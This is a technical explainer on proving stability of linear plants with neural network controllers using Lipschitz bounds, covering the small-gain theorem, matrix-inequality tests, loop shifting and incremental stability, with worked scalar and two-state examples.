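# Small-gain and incremental stability certificates from Lipschitz bounds of neural controllers

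## Feedback loops with a neural controller, and what a stability certificate proves

A neural controller is a neural network that uses measurements of a physical system's state to set the system's input, such as the torque on a pendulum or the thrust of a spacecraft. Engineers usually obtain one by reinforcement learning or by training a network to imitate an existing controller. The resulting function has many weights and no obvious structure, and engineers need to know whether the system it controls will settle or diverge. A stability certificate is a mathematical proof that the system settles, and a computer can often find one by solving an optimisation problem. One family of certificates needs only one number describing the network, its Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the control input can change for a given change in the state.

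### The loop, and why simulation cannot settle the question

Control engineers call the system under control the plant. The standard setting has a linear plant that moves in discrete time steps and a feedforward network π that maps the state to the input:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k),  u(k) = π(x(k)).

Here x(k) is the state at step k (for example, positions and velocities), u(k) is the control input, and A and B are fixed matrices. Each layer of the network turns its input w into φ(Ww + b), where W contains the layer's weights and b its biases. The activation function φ acts on each neuron separately; common choices are tanh and ReLU, which is max(0, v). The plant and controller form a closed loop because each one's output is the other's input.

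Simulating a feedback loop from many initial states can't prove that it is stable, because finitely many runs of finite length leave out infinitely many initial states and everything that happens after the runs stop. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) notes that Monte Carlo simulation can investigate stability but gives no formal guarantee. For example, take the scalar plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) with the one-neuron controller u = −tanh(x). Every run that starts between −4 and 4 converges to zero, so a thousand random starts from that interval all converge. A run from 5.1 diverges, and after fifty steps the state has passed 900. Because tanh never exceeds 1, the controller can't offset the plant's growth of 20 per cent a step once the state is beyond about 5. The region of attraction, meaning the set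 of initial states from which the loop converges, therefore ends near ±5, but the thousand runs don't reveal this boundary.

### Slopes, sectors and gains

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number c such that ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ c‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y. For 2tanh(x) it is 2, the slope at the origin. The exact constant is hard to compute for all but small networks, so the proofs use a Lipschitz bound L, which is any number provably at least as large as the constant, such as 2.5 for 2tanh(x).

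Bounds for a whole network start from its neurons. An activation function is slope-restricted in [α, β] if every line through two points of its graph has a slope between α and β. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid are all slope-restricted in [0, 1] (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019, *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*). Between v = −1 and v = 3, for instance, ReLU rises from 0 to 3, a slope of 3/4. A sector bound is a weaker condition, which only requires the graph to lie between the lines αv and βv through the origin. For example, v·sin²(v) lies in the sector [0, 1] although its slopes are unbounded.

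The gain of a system is the largest ratio of output energy to input energy over all inputs, with the system starting from rest. Energy here means the square root of the sum of a signal's squared values over time. The plant x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + u(k) has gain 2 from u to x; a long constant input of 1 pushes the state towards 2. The gain of a static function, one without memory, can be read off its graph. Lecture notes from LTH, the engineering faculty at Lund University, show that a scalar function has gain K if it stays under the line Kx and touches it.

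Incremental gain is the same ratio taken between two runs of the system, comparing how far apart the outputs are with how far apart the inputs were. For a linear system it equals the ordinary gain, but for x·sin²(x) the gain is 1 and the incremental gain is infinite. A feedforward network is a static function, so its incremental gain is its Lipschitz constant. If π(0) = 0, that constant also bounds the network's ordinary gain, as setting one of the two inputs to zero shows. Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, looked for conditions that make a feedback system both bounded and continuous, which in present terms are statements about gain and incremental gain.

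### Lyapunov functions and matrix inequalities

A Lyapunov function V is a positive function of the state that decreases along every trajectory. For x(k+1) = 0.5x(k), V(x) = x² will do, since it falls to a quarter of its value at each step. The argument from decrease to convergence is short. Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, asks for V ≥ 0 and

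V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) ≤ −‖x(k)‖².

When we add these inequalities from step 0 to step N, everything on the left cancels except the first and last values of V. The sum of all the ‖x(k)‖² therefore cannot exceed V(x(0)), however large N is. Terms with a finite total must shrink to zero, so x(k) → 0. Verifying the inequality for all states proves this convergence from every initial state, which no number of simulations could do.

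For a linear loop x(k+1) = Ax(k), the usual candidate is V(x) = xᵀPx, with P a symmetric positive definite matrix. The decrease condition is AᵀPA − P ≺ 0, where ≺ 0 means negative definite. This is a linear matrix inequality (LMI) because it is linear in the unknown P, though quadratic in A. In the scalar case it becomes a²p − p < 0, which every p > 0 satisfies when a = 0.5 and none satisfies when a = 2. *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory* (Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues, 1994) dates the first LMI to about 1890, when Lyapunov showed that the continuous-time version has a solution exactly when the linear system is stable. Engineers solved small LMIs by hand in the 1940s, and computers have solved large ones efficiently since interior-point algorithms appeared in the late 1980s. The optimisation problem of finding the unknown matrices is called a semidefinite program.

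A neural controller is nonlinear, so these inequalities describe it with a quadratic constraint, which is a quadratic inequality that all its input-output pairs satisfy. If u = π(x) and |π(x)| ≤ L|x|, the constraint is L²x² − u² ≥ 0. For a neuron with slopes in [0, 1], whose input changes by δv and whose output changes by δw, the constraint is δw(δv − δw) ≥ 0; the ReLU example above gives 3 × (4 − 3) = 3. This format is useful because the change in xᵀPx is also quadratic, so adding the constraint to the decrease condition with a nonnegative weight still gives an LMI.

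### Three claims that go by the name of stability

Papers on neural controllers use "stable" for at least three different properties, and a certificate for one need not deliver the others.

The most familiar guarantee is convergence to a known equilibrium, a state x̄ that satisfies x̄ = Ax̄ + Bπ(x̄), so the loop does not leave it. Korda's definition of global asymptotic stability requires every trajectory to converge to the equilibrium (the origin, in Korda's setting). It also requires trajectories that start close enough to stay close for all time, which rules out long excursions on the way. Exponential stability adds a rate, ‖x(k)‖ ≤ Cαᵏ‖x(0)‖ with α < 1. The guarantee can also be local. The certificates of Yin and colleagues prove that a particular ellipsoid lies inside the region of attraction, but they do not establish what happens outside it.

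A finite gain from disturbance to error limits the error in a loop that is continually disturbed, for example by wind, sensor noise or the random exploration of a learning algorithm. *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning* (Jin and Lavaei, 2018) certifies this property. In the loop x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) − 0.3tanh(x(k)) + d(k), the part without d has magnitude at most 0.5|x(k)|, so the gain from d to x is at most 2. An engineer can use this gain to bound the error that a disturbance of given energy can cause. But the usual definition assumes that zero input and zero state give zero output, so here too the engineer has to know the resting point beforehand.

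Incremental stability drops the resting point and compares trajectories with each other. Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, call a system contracting if any two trajectories a and b under the same input satisfy

‖xᵃ(k) − xᵇ(k)‖ ≤ β αᵏ ‖xᵃ(0) − xᵇ(0)‖, with α < 1.

The constant β allows the gap to grow for a while before it shrinks. Without the exponential rate, the bound may be any function of the initial gap and the elapsed time that tends to zero over time.

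Convergence to a single point does not guarantee incremental stability, and incremental stability does not guarantee convergence to a point. *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems* (Tran, Rüffer and Kellett, 2016) shows that the properties are distinct in both directions, and two scalar examples illustrate this. In the system x(k+1) = ½x(k)·sin²(x(k)), the magnitude of the state at least halves at every step, so the origin is exponentially stable. But a trajectory that starts at 100π moves to 0 in one step, while one that starts 1.57 higher moves to about 158. The same initial gap grows even more further from the origin, so no bound that depends only on the initial gap can hold. In the system x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + k, the gap between any two trajectories halves at every step, but every trajectory approaches the line 2k − 4 and so grows without bound.

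### What biases do to the equilibrium

If all biases are zero and the activation function satisfies φ(0) = 0, the network's output at the origin is zero and the origin is an equilibrium. Training rarely leaves the biases at zero. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) adopt the incremental view in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* because nonzero biases may shift the equilibrium or leave the loop without one.

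Even in one dimension, a bias in the controller's output can move the equilibrium or eliminate it. Adding a bias of 0.1 to the loop x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) − 0.3tanh(x(k)) moves its equilibrium from 0 to about 0.125. The plant x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) with u(k) = −0.5tanh(x(k)) converges to the origin, but if the output bias is 0.6, an equilibrium would need 0.5tanh(x) = 0.6, which has no solution. The state then increases by at least 0.1 at every step.

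One remedy is to compute the shifted equilibrium first and centre the analysis there, as Yin and colleagues do. This works for one operating point, but Barbara and colleagues argue that it is not enough for learned policies, which must work across a wide range of conditions, including some absent from the training data.

Comparing two trajectories avoids the problem, because the output bias cancels in π(x) − π(y). Biases inside the network do not cancel, but they only shift each neuron's input along its activation curve, and the slope restriction holds between any two points on that curve. A Lipschitz bound derived only from slope restrictions therefore does not depend on the biases.

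If the plant and the network do not change over time, a proof of contraction also shows, by Banach's fixed-point theorem, that the loop has exactly one equilibrium, whose location depends on the biases. A loop with a time-varying component may have no equilibrium. Wang and colleagues construct the loop x(k+1) = (0.5 + β(k))x(k) + b, in which b is the constant output of a one-neuron network and β(k) alternates between 0.2 and 0.1. Its trajectories converge to one another but not to a point; with b = 1 they all end up alternating between about 2.76 and 2.93. If any trajectory of an incrementally stable loop does converge to a point, all the others converge to the same point.

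### Replacing the network by a set of functions

Lipschitz-based certificates treat the trained network as an arbitrary function π that satisfies ‖π(x) − π(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for every x and y, where L is a fixed constant. Because the stability proof uses no other property of π, it holds for every such function, including the network.

Suppose the plant is x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + u(k) and the controller has Lipschitz constant L = 0.3. If two trajectories differ by δ, then at the next step they differ by at most 0.5|δ| + 0.3|δ| = 0.8|δ|, so they converge. This argument doesn't depend on the number of neurons or layers in the network. The small-gain theorem extends it to plants with many states. The loop is stable if the product of the gains around it is below one. Here the plant's gain is 2 and the controller's is 0.3, so the product is 0.6.

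When only gain about the origin matters, the set can be enlarged to all functions with ‖π(x)‖ ≤ L‖x‖. *Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability* takes a Lipschitz-bounded controller with π(0) = 0 and turns the bound into a quadratic constraint that can be used in an LMI.

The 2021 paper measures states and inputs by their largest entry instead of their Euclidean length, so its L is not interchangeable with the one used here. Jin and Lavaei describe their set in more detail, with lower and upper limits on every partial derivative of the controller. Their certificate holds for any policy that stays within those limits, even while learning is changing its weights.

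The drawback is that the set also contains functions other than the network. With L = 0.5 it includes u = 0.5x, which turns the same plant into x(k+1) = x(k), a loop that never converges. No valid proof can therefore establish convergence for the whole set, even though the set also includes u = −0.5tanh(x), which does stabilise the plant.

### Sound tests and complete tests

A test is sound if it never certifies an unstable loop, and complete if it certifies every stable one. The set argument is sound as long as L is an upper bound. Estimating L from the steepest slope in a sample of inputs would not guarantee soundness, since the sample can miss the steepest point and make the estimate too low. The argument is not complete, as the example of −0.5tanh(x) shows.

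No algorithm can correctly decide, for every linear plant with a ReLU controller, whether the closed loop is globally asymptotically stable. Korda proved this using an earlier theorem that stability is undecidable for systems of the form x(k+1) = sat(Dx(k)), where sat clips each entry to the interval from −1 to 1. Since sat(x) = ReLU(x+1) − ReLU(x−1) − 1, a small ReLU network reproduces any of these systems exactly. It follows that no computable formula can give in advance the size of the semidefinite program needed to certify a given stable loop.

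*The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (Löfberg, 2026) extends the undecidability result to model predictive control, where the controller solves a small optimisation problem at each step. It also cites the earlier result that stability is undecidable for continuous piecewise-affine systems with as few as three state variables, and ReLU networks can represent any continuous piecewise-affine map.

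Every sound test that always terminates therefore rejects some stable loops, so a rejection is not evidence of instability. Accordingly, Wang and colleagues' algorithm returns either "CERTIFIED" or "UNKNOWN". Showing that a loop is not globally stable requires different evidence, such as a second equilibrium. For example, the loop x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − tanh(x(k)) has an equilibrium at 0 and another near 5.

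## How a Lipschitz bound proves stability through the small-gain test

By the small-gain theorem, the loop is stable if γL < 1, where L is the network's Lipschitz bound and γ is the plant's gain.

### Where the theorem comes from

*Input–Output Stability* (Teel, Georgiou and colleagues, 2011) traces the subject to the electronic feedback amplifier that H. S. Black developed in 1927. Nyquist and Bode then built design tools for linear feedback loops at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1930s and 1940s. Researchers, chiefly George Zames at MIT, Irwin Sandberg at Bell and V. M. Popov, extended the work to nonlinear systems in the late 1950s and early 1960s.

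A nonlinear system has no single amplification factor, because the factor depends on the input. According to *Graphical Nonlinear System Analysis* (Chaffey, Forni and Sepulchre, 2021), Zames therefore took the worst case over all pairs of inputs, which is the incremental gain. In his 1966 paper, he looked for conditions on each component separately that guarantee good behaviour once the components are connected, which he called open-loop conditions. Desoer and Vidyasagar's textbook *Feedback Systems: Input-Output Properties* (1975) also uses incremental properties heavily, but Chaffey and colleagues observe that most later work measured gain only relative to the zero input.

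*Small-Gain Theorem for ISS Systems and Applications* (Jiang, Teel and Praly, 1994) later generalized the theorem by letting each gain vary with the size of the signal. Each gain is then a function, and the condition is that a suitable composition of the two functions stays below the identity. A network with a Lipschitz bound doesn't need this generalization, since one constant bounds its gain for signals of every size.

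### The proof, and what it assumes

Suppose π(0) = 0, so that L bounds the network's ordinary gain as well. (Comparing pairs of trajectories removes this assumption.) Add a disturbance d₁ to the control input and a disturbance d₂ to the measurement. The plant then receives u = π(v) + d₁ and produces x, and the network receives v = x + d₂. Write ‖u‖_T for the energy of u up to time T. With the plant starting from rest, the two gains give

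‖u‖_T ≤ ‖d₁‖_T + L‖v‖_T,

‖v‖_T ≤ ‖d₂‖_T + γ‖u‖_T.

Substituting the second line into the first gives ‖u‖_T ≤ ‖d₁‖_T + L‖d₂‖_T + γL‖u‖_T. If γL < 1, the last term can move to the left:

‖u‖_T ≤ (‖d₁‖_T + L‖d₂‖_T) / (1 − γL).

So disturbances of finite energy produce control inputs of finite energy, however long the loop runs. The factor 1/(1 − γL) is the sum of the series 1 + γL + (γL)² + …, where each successive term accounts for one more trip around the loop.

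The proof truncates the signals at time T because the subtraction is valid only for finite numbers. If u had infinite energy, the inequality for the complete signals would be ∞ ≤ ∞, which proves nothing. Truncation is allowed because the plant and the feedforward network are both causal, meaning that the output of each up to time T depends only on its input up to time T. For causal systems, a gain bound on complete signals of finite energy is equivalent to the same bound on truncated signals. *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps* (Khong and van der Schaft, 2017) uses this standard fact throughout.

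The loop equations must also have a solution, a property that control engineers call well-posedness. Teel and colleagues give an example of failure in which both components copy their input to their output. The equations then have a solution only if d₁ + d₂ = 0. This can't happen in the loop x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bπ(x(k)), because the present state determines the next one.

Finally, both gains must be finite. For a network that is no restriction, but for the plant it is a severe one.

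The theorem assumes that the system starts from rest, but stability questions usually involve a nonzero initial state. For a linear plant, the argument extends easily. The state is the sum of the free response Aᵏx(0), which is the plant's motion without control, and the response to u. If the free response has finite energy E, the same argument gives ‖x‖_T ≤ E + γL‖x‖_T, hence ‖x‖_T ≤ E/(1 − γL) for every T. The state therefore has finite total energy and must tend to zero. For the plant x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + u(k) with L = 0.3, E is about 1.15|x(0)| and γL is 0.6, so the energy of the state is at most 2.89|x(0)|. The policy u = 0.3x, which satisfies the Lipschitz bound, gives an energy of 1.67|x(0)|. The estimate is about 1.7 times this value, but it still proves convergence.

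Teel and colleagues also illustrate the theorem with a plot in which both components are treated as static, with u on the horizontal axis and x on the vertical axis. The plant confines the pair (u, x) to a double cone around the horizontal axis, |x| ≤ γ|u|, and the controller confines it to a double cone around the vertical axis, |x| ≥ |u|/L. When γ < 1/L, the cones meet only at the origin, so without disturbances the only signal that satisfies both constraints is zero.

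### The test as a matrix inequality

For a linear plant whose full state goes to the network, a computer can run the small-gain test by searching for a positive definite matrix P such that

[ AᵀPA − P + I,  AᵀPB ;  BᵀPA,  BᵀPB − I/L² ] ≺ 0,

where the semicolon separates the two rows of blocks. Wang and colleagues obtain this LMI as a special case of a larger one that also covers disturbances and uncertain components. They write the Lipschitz bound as √L, so 1/L stands in their version where 1/L² stands here.

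To see why a solution proves stability, multiply the matrix on the right by the column vector with entries x and u, and on the left by its transpose. The four blocks containing A and B combine into (Ax + Bu)ᵀP(Ax + Bu), which is the value of V(x) = xᵀPx at the next state. Since the inequality is strict, there is some small ε > 0 for which

V(Ax + Bu) − V(x) + ‖x‖² − ‖u‖²/L² ≤ −ε(‖x‖² + ‖u‖²)

for every x and every u. Nothing about the controller has entered yet, so this is a statement about the plant alone. V acts as a store of energy. It may grow when the input is large, but by less than ‖u‖²/L² − ‖x‖².

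Now let the network choose u. Because ‖u‖ ≤ L‖x‖, the quantity ‖x‖² − ‖u‖²/L² is never negative, and deleting it from the left side keeps the inequality true:

V(x(k+1)) − V(x(k)) ≤ −ε‖x(k)‖².

V therefore falls at every step, and summing these inequalities shows that x(k) → 0. The convergence is exponential because V(x) ≤ λ‖x‖², where λ is the largest eigenvalue of P, so each step multiplies V by at most 1 − ε/λ.

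The same inequality, summed without a controller, reveals what the LMI measures. Start the plant at x(0) = 0 and apply any input. The V terms cancel in pairs, leaving

Σ‖x(k)‖² ≤ (1/L² − ε) Σ‖u(k)‖².

So the energy of the state is less than 1/L times the energy of the input, which means γ < 1/L. Conversely, if A is stable and γ < 1/L, a suitable P exists by the bounded real lemma. The LMI and the small-gain test are therefore equivalent for this plant.

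Engineers can also compute γ from the plant's frequency response, G(ω) = (e^{iω}I − A)⁻¹B, which describes how the plant amplifies and delays a sinusoid of frequency ω. The gain γ is the maximum over ω of the largest singular value of G(ω), which is the most that G(ω) can stretch a vector. This follows from Parseval's theorem. A signal's energy is the sum of the energies of its frequencies, so the plant cannot amplify any signal more than the sinusoid it amplifies most.

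The peak can be high even when the plant settles quickly. Take the plant

x₁(k+1) = 0.5x₁(k) + 2x₂(k),  x₂(k+1) = 0.5x₂(k) + u(k).

Both eigenvalues of A are 0.5, as in the scalar example, where the gain was 2. Here the plant's gain is 8.25, the length of the state (8, 2) that the plant settles at under a constant input of 1. To pass the small-gain test, the network's Lipschitz bound must be below 1/8.25, or about 0.12.

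The LMI is linear in both P and 1/L², so a single semidefinite program finds the largest L for which the test proves stability. The matrix has one row for each state and each control input, so its size does not depend on the size of the network. An engineer can compute this limit once and compare the Lipschitz bound of each newly trained network with it.

In the scalar case x(k+1) = ax(k) + bπ(x(k)), the peak of |b/(e^{iω} − a)| is |b|/(1 − |a|), and the test becomes

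|a| + |b|L < 1.

The LMI gives the same result by elementary algebra. It holds if some number p makes a 2 × 2 matrix negative definite, and if any p works, then p = 1/(|b|L) does. With a = 0.5, b = 1 and L = 0.3, this gives p = 3.33. The diagonal entries are then −1.5 and −7.8 and the determinant is 8.9, so the matrix is negative definite. At L = 0.5 the best choice is p = 2, but the determinant is exactly zero, so the test fails, as expected when |a| + |b|L = 1.

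### The plant must be stable without the network

The zero controller, π(x) = 0, satisfies every Lipschitz bound. A certificate that covers all controllers with bound L therefore covers the loop with no control, which converges only if the plant is stable by itself. The top-left block of the LMI imposes this requirement, since AᵀPA − P + I ≺ 0 implies the Lyapunov inequality for A.

No value of L passes the small-gain test for the loop x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + π(x(k)), because the top-left entry of the test matrix, 0.44p + 1, is positive for every p > 0. If L is below 0.2, then |x(k+1)| is at least (1.2 − L)|x(k)|, which exceeds |x(k)|, so a small Lipschitz bound proves that this loop is unstable.

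This limitation comes from the theorem, not from feedback itself. Teel and colleagues point out that a stable loop doesn't require either component to be stable, and that two stable components can form an unstable loop. Controllers are often built because the plant would diverge or drift without them, so a test that accepts only stable plants would leave out much of the subject.

### Re-centring the network

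The remedy is to split the network into a linear part and a remainder. In the example, write π(x) = −0.7x + r(x). The loop becomes

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + r(x(k)),

and it passes if r has a Lipschitz bound below 0.5. The closed loop is exactly what it was before. Only the boundary between "plant" and "controller" has moved, which is why control engineers call the step loop shifting.

More generally, we can write π(x) = Kx + r(x) for a chosen matrix K, replace A with A + BK in the LMI, and replace L with a Lipschitz bound for r. Every certificate then covers the controller u = Kx instead of the zero controller, so this linear controller must stabilise the plant.

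The example accepts any scalar controller whose slopes all stay within a distance of less than 0.5 from −0.7, that is, strictly inside the interval from −1.2 to −0.2. Moving the centre to K = −1.2 cancels the plant's own dynamics, so the remainder may have any bound below 1 and the interval widens to −2.2 to −0.2. The slopes strictly inside this interval are exactly those for which a linear controller stabilises this plant. The circle criterion, a classical stability test for loops with one sector-bounded nonlinearity, is related. *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems. II* (Zames, 1966) developed conditions of this kind as circles in the frequency plane, and *Generalized Necessary and Sufficient Robust Boundedness Results for Feedback Systems* (Cyrus and Lessard, 2021) notes that loop shifting connects the circle and small-gain theorems.

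Re-centring only helps if the bound on r comes from analysing r itself. The triangle inequality gives the bound L + ‖K‖ without further analysis, but this bound doesn't help. In the scalar case the test becomes |a + bK| + |b||K| + |b|L < 1, and the first two terms always add up to at least |a|, so it is no easier to pass than the test without re-centring, |a| + |b|L < 1. Re-centring helps when the network's slopes cluster around K, which can't be determined from L alone. The remainder r(x) = π(x) − Kx is a network with an extra linear connection from input to output, so methods that bound networks neuron by neuron can bound r directly.

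Some controllers fail the small-gain test for every choice of K. If the output layer is a tanh, the control input is bounded, and far from the origin the remainder r is almost exactly −Kx. Its Lipschitz constant is then at least ‖K‖, which leads to the same futile sum just described. For an unstable plant, the test is correct to reject the controller, because the loop diverges from some distant initial states, as x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − tanh(x(k)) does. Certifying such a controller requires a local argument, which bounds r in a limited region and shows separately that the state never leaves it.

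A common design avoids the difficulty by keeping the linear part of the controller outside the network. In a spacecraft docking study, Wang and colleagues command a thrust of K x(k) + π(x(k)), where K comes from LQR, a standard method for designing linear controllers, and the network π supplies a bounded correction. Without thrust, a spacecraft displaced along one of the two axes stays displaced, so the plant alone would fail the test. With the LQR term counted as part of the plant, the small-gain method certifies the loop, even if the thrusters' strength is off by up to 5 per cent.

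Choosing K involves a compromise, because the value that makes A + BK settle fastest may not be the one that fits the network most closely and so leaves the smallest remainder. The test depends on the product of the two gains. Natural candidates for K are the LQR gain used to train the network and the network's slope at the equilibrium.

### Changing the units

The result of the small-gain test can depend on the units chosen for each state, such as metres or kilometres for position, even though stability does not. The Euclidean norm adds the squares of quantities that may have different units, so scaling the states by different factors can change whether a loop passes. Multiplying every state by the same factor has no effect on the result, because the plant's gain rises by the same factor as the Lipschitz bound falls.

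For example, suppose a controller links two separate plants, each of the form xᵢ(k+1) = 0.5xᵢ(k) + uᵢ(k), through u₁ = 2tanh(x₂) and u₂ = 0.02tanh(x₁). The combined plant has gain 2 and the controller has Lipschitz constant 2, so their product is 4, far above the limit of 1. If x₁ and u₁ are measured in a unit ten times as large, the plant's equations and gain stay the same, but the maximum slope of the first link falls from 2 to 0.2 and that of the second rises from 0.02 to 0.2. The controller's Lipschitz constant is then 0.2, so the product falls to 0.4 and the loop passes the test.

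In matrix form, the rescaling replaces x by Rx and u by Su, where R and S are invertible matrices. Let M be a Lipschitz bound for the network in the new units, so that ‖Sπ(x) − Sπ(y)‖ ≤ M‖R(x − y)‖. In the LMI, RᵀR replaces the identity in the top-left block, and SᵀS/M² replaces I/L² in the bottom-right block.

An ordinary Lipschitz routine can compute M. Wang and colleagues absorb the input scaling into the network by replacing the first layer's weights W₁ with W₁R⁻¹, then run the routine. If the last layer is linear, its weights can absorb the output scaling in the same way. Choosing R and S well is harder, because each change of units requires a new Lipschitz bound. No choice of units lets an unstable plant pass the test, because the top-left block still contains the Lyapunov inequality for A.

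### When the condition is also necessary

A loop can still be stable when γL reaches one, but the small-gain test no longer proves it. For a scalar plant with |a| + |b|L = 1, either u = Lx or u = −Lx keeps the state from converging to zero, as u = 0.5x did for the plant x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + u(k).

The same construction works for larger plants if the gain peaks at frequency zero, as it does for the two-state plant with gain 8.25. A constant input of 1 holds that plant's state at (8, 2), so a policy that returns 1 at (8, 2) keeps the state there forever. The linear policy with the smallest Lipschitz constant that does this is u = 0.118x₁ + 0.029x₂, and its constant is 0.121, or 1/8.25. The small-gain limit therefore cannot be improved for this plant, even if the controller must be a fixed matrix.

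Matters change when the peak lies at an intermediate frequency. Consider a plant that turns its state by a quarter circle at every step while shrinking it by a tenth:

x₁(k+1) = −0.9x₂(k) + u(k),  x₂(k+1) = 0.9x₁(k).

The system responds most strongly to an input that repeats every four steps, and its gain is 7.08, so the test allows L up to 0.141. Every linear policy u = k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ with a Lipschitz constant below 0.211 leaves this loop stable, so the test needlessly rejects those with constants between 0.141 and 0.211.

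The operator that makes 0.141 the true limit has a memory. It is

u(k) = −0.105x₁(k−1) − 0.0945x₂(k),

and its gain is 0.141. Since x₂(k) equals 0.9x₁(k−1), the two terms reinforce each other, and the loop reduces to x₁(k+1) = −x₁(k−1), an oscillation that never dies out. By using last step's measurement alongside the current one, the operator achieves the effect of u = −0.211x₂ with two-thirds of the gain.

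A memoryless controller can also prevent this loop from converging if it is discontinuous. Let u have magnitude 0.141‖x‖ and the opposite sign to x₂. From (1, −0.9), the loop cycles forever through the four states (±1, ±0.9). This controller satisfies ‖π(x)‖ ≤ 0.141‖x‖, but it jumps where x₂ changes sign, which no network with a finite Lipschitz constant can do. A continuous function with the same outputs at (1, 0.9) and (1, −0.9) must change by 0.38 over a distance of 1.8, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 0.211.

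Cyrus and Lessard prove a general theorem that separates the two issues in this example. Whenever the small-gain condition fails, there are signals that obey the plant's equations and the gain inequality but grow out of proportion to the disturbances. The other issue is whether any controller in the class under consideration produces those signals. If the class is rich enough, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. For memoryless operators, even time-varying ones, the classical small-gain theorem is only sufficient.

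Necessity results therefore let the unknown component have memory, and most of them take the plant to be linear and time-invariant. The worst operator can then be a fixed gain followed by a time delay. Khong and van der Schaft prove a version in which the loop stays bounded for every operator of gain at most α exactly when the plant's gain is below 1/α. Their proof uses the S-procedure lossless theorem, in which Megretski and Treil showed that if the signals of a linear time-invariant system satisfy one quadratic energy inequality whenever they satisfy another, then a weighted sum of the two inequalities proves this implication. Adding the network's constraint to the LMI is the same step, so it introduces no conservatism for this large class of operators.

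A trained feedforward network is static and Lipschitz, so it belongs to a much narrower class than the one small gain covers, and a sharper test may certify it where small gain does not. The broader class is useful in practice because it includes networks that act on delayed measurements. A delay doesn't change the energy of a signal, so it doesn't change the network's gain. For example, the loop x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + π(x(k−d)) with L = 0.3 is stable for every delay d, and the original certificate already proves it. After re-centring, the certificate covers only delays in r, because it assumes that the linear part Kx acts without delay.

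## How the same bound proves incremental stability and contraction

The small-gain proof assumed π(0) = 0 because a Lipschitz bound limits only how much the network's output changes, not the output itself. Incremental stability is a claim about changes, so the assumption is no longer necessary. Take two trajectories x and y of the same loop, and write δx = x − y for the gap between them and δu = π(x) − π(y) for the gap between their control inputs. Then ‖δu(k)‖ ≤ L‖δx(k)‖ at every step, whatever the network's biases are. Subtracting one plant equation from the other gives

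δx(k+1) = Aδx(k) + Bδu(k).

The gap therefore evolves like the state of a loop with the same plant and a controller of gain at most L, so the small-gain argument applies to it directly. Chen, Khong and Sepulchre (2025) note in *Soft and Hard Scaled Relative Graphs for Nonlinear Feedback Stability* that Zames considered the incremental property the proper definition of stability for nonlinear systems, because in practice a small change in input should not cause a drastic change in output.

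### The energy argument for two trajectories

The small-gain LMI needs no modification. If P solves it, evaluate V(z) = zᵀPz at the gap instead of the state. The same steps as before give

V(δx(k+1)) − V(δx(k)) ≤ −ε‖δx(k)‖².

The loop is also contracting with the same exponential rate, α = √(1 − ε/λ), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of P. The constant β is the square root of the ratio of λ to the smallest eigenvalue of P.

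A β above 1 can reflect real growth in the distance between trajectories. When the control is zero, the two-state plant with gain 8.25 turns a gap of (0, 1) into (2, 0.5) in one step, so the Euclidean distance roughly doubles before it shrinks. V still decreases at every step because it weights a gap in the second state more heavily than one in the first.

The argument also limits how far a disturbance can push a trajectory off course. Suppose that d(k) enters the plant together with u(k), and that two runs have different disturbances. If some P, g and τ > 0 satisfy

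V(δx(k+1)) − V(δx(k)) + ‖δx(k)‖² − g²‖δd(k)‖² + τ(‖δx(k)‖² − ‖δu(k)‖²/L²) ≤ 0

for all values of the gaps, then the network's Lipschitz bound makes the last bracket nonnegative and it can go. Summing over time leaves

Σ‖δx(k)‖² ≤ g² Σ‖δd(k)‖² + V(δx(0)).

For runs that start from the same state, g is an upper bound on the loop's incremental gain from disturbance to state. An engineer can use it to compare a run with a gust of wind to the same run without it, even if neither settles at a known point. For x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + π(x(k)) + d(k) with L = 0.3, the smallest value of g is 5, and the controller u = 0.3x attains it. Wang and colleagues set τ = 1 in the condition and count the disturbance among the network's inputs, which gives a slightly looser bound of 5.44 for this loop.

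Their version also allows an uncertain component, such as a thruster whose strength is off by a few per cent. The quadratic constraint on this component has to hold only for the running total from the start to each later time, not at every step, so V can rise on some steps. But the sum of V over all steps stays below a fixed multiple of V's initial value, so the gap still tends to zero. This version of the proof doesn't give an exponential rate.

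Another proof works with whole signals and needs no state-space model. Chaffey, Kharitenko and colleagues (2024), in *A homotopy theorem for incremental stability*, consider a loop of two components with incremental gains γ₁ and γ₂. Following a signal once around the loop defines a map from signals to signals, which multiplies the distance between any two of them by at most γ₁γ₂. If γ₁γ₂ < 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem gives exactly one signal that the map leaves unchanged. The loop equations therefore have exactly one solution for each external input, whereas the earlier proof had to assume that a solution exists.

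The signal version requires each component to turn signals of finite energy into signals of finite energy, and a network with biases can violate this requirement. For example, a controller with π(0) = 0.1 turns the zero signal into a constant 0.1, whose energy is infinite. The argument with V covers this controller because its sums contain only differences.

### Adding up sensitivities

For a nonlinear plant x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), there is a cruder test that requires no semidefinite program. Let L_x and L_u bound the plant's sensitivity to its state and its input:

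‖f(x, u) − f(y, v)‖ ≤ L_x‖x − y‖ + L_u‖u − v‖.

Substituting u = π(x) and v = π(y) shows that one step of the loop multiplies any gap by at most L_x + L_u·L. The loop is contracting if

L_x + L_u·L < 1.

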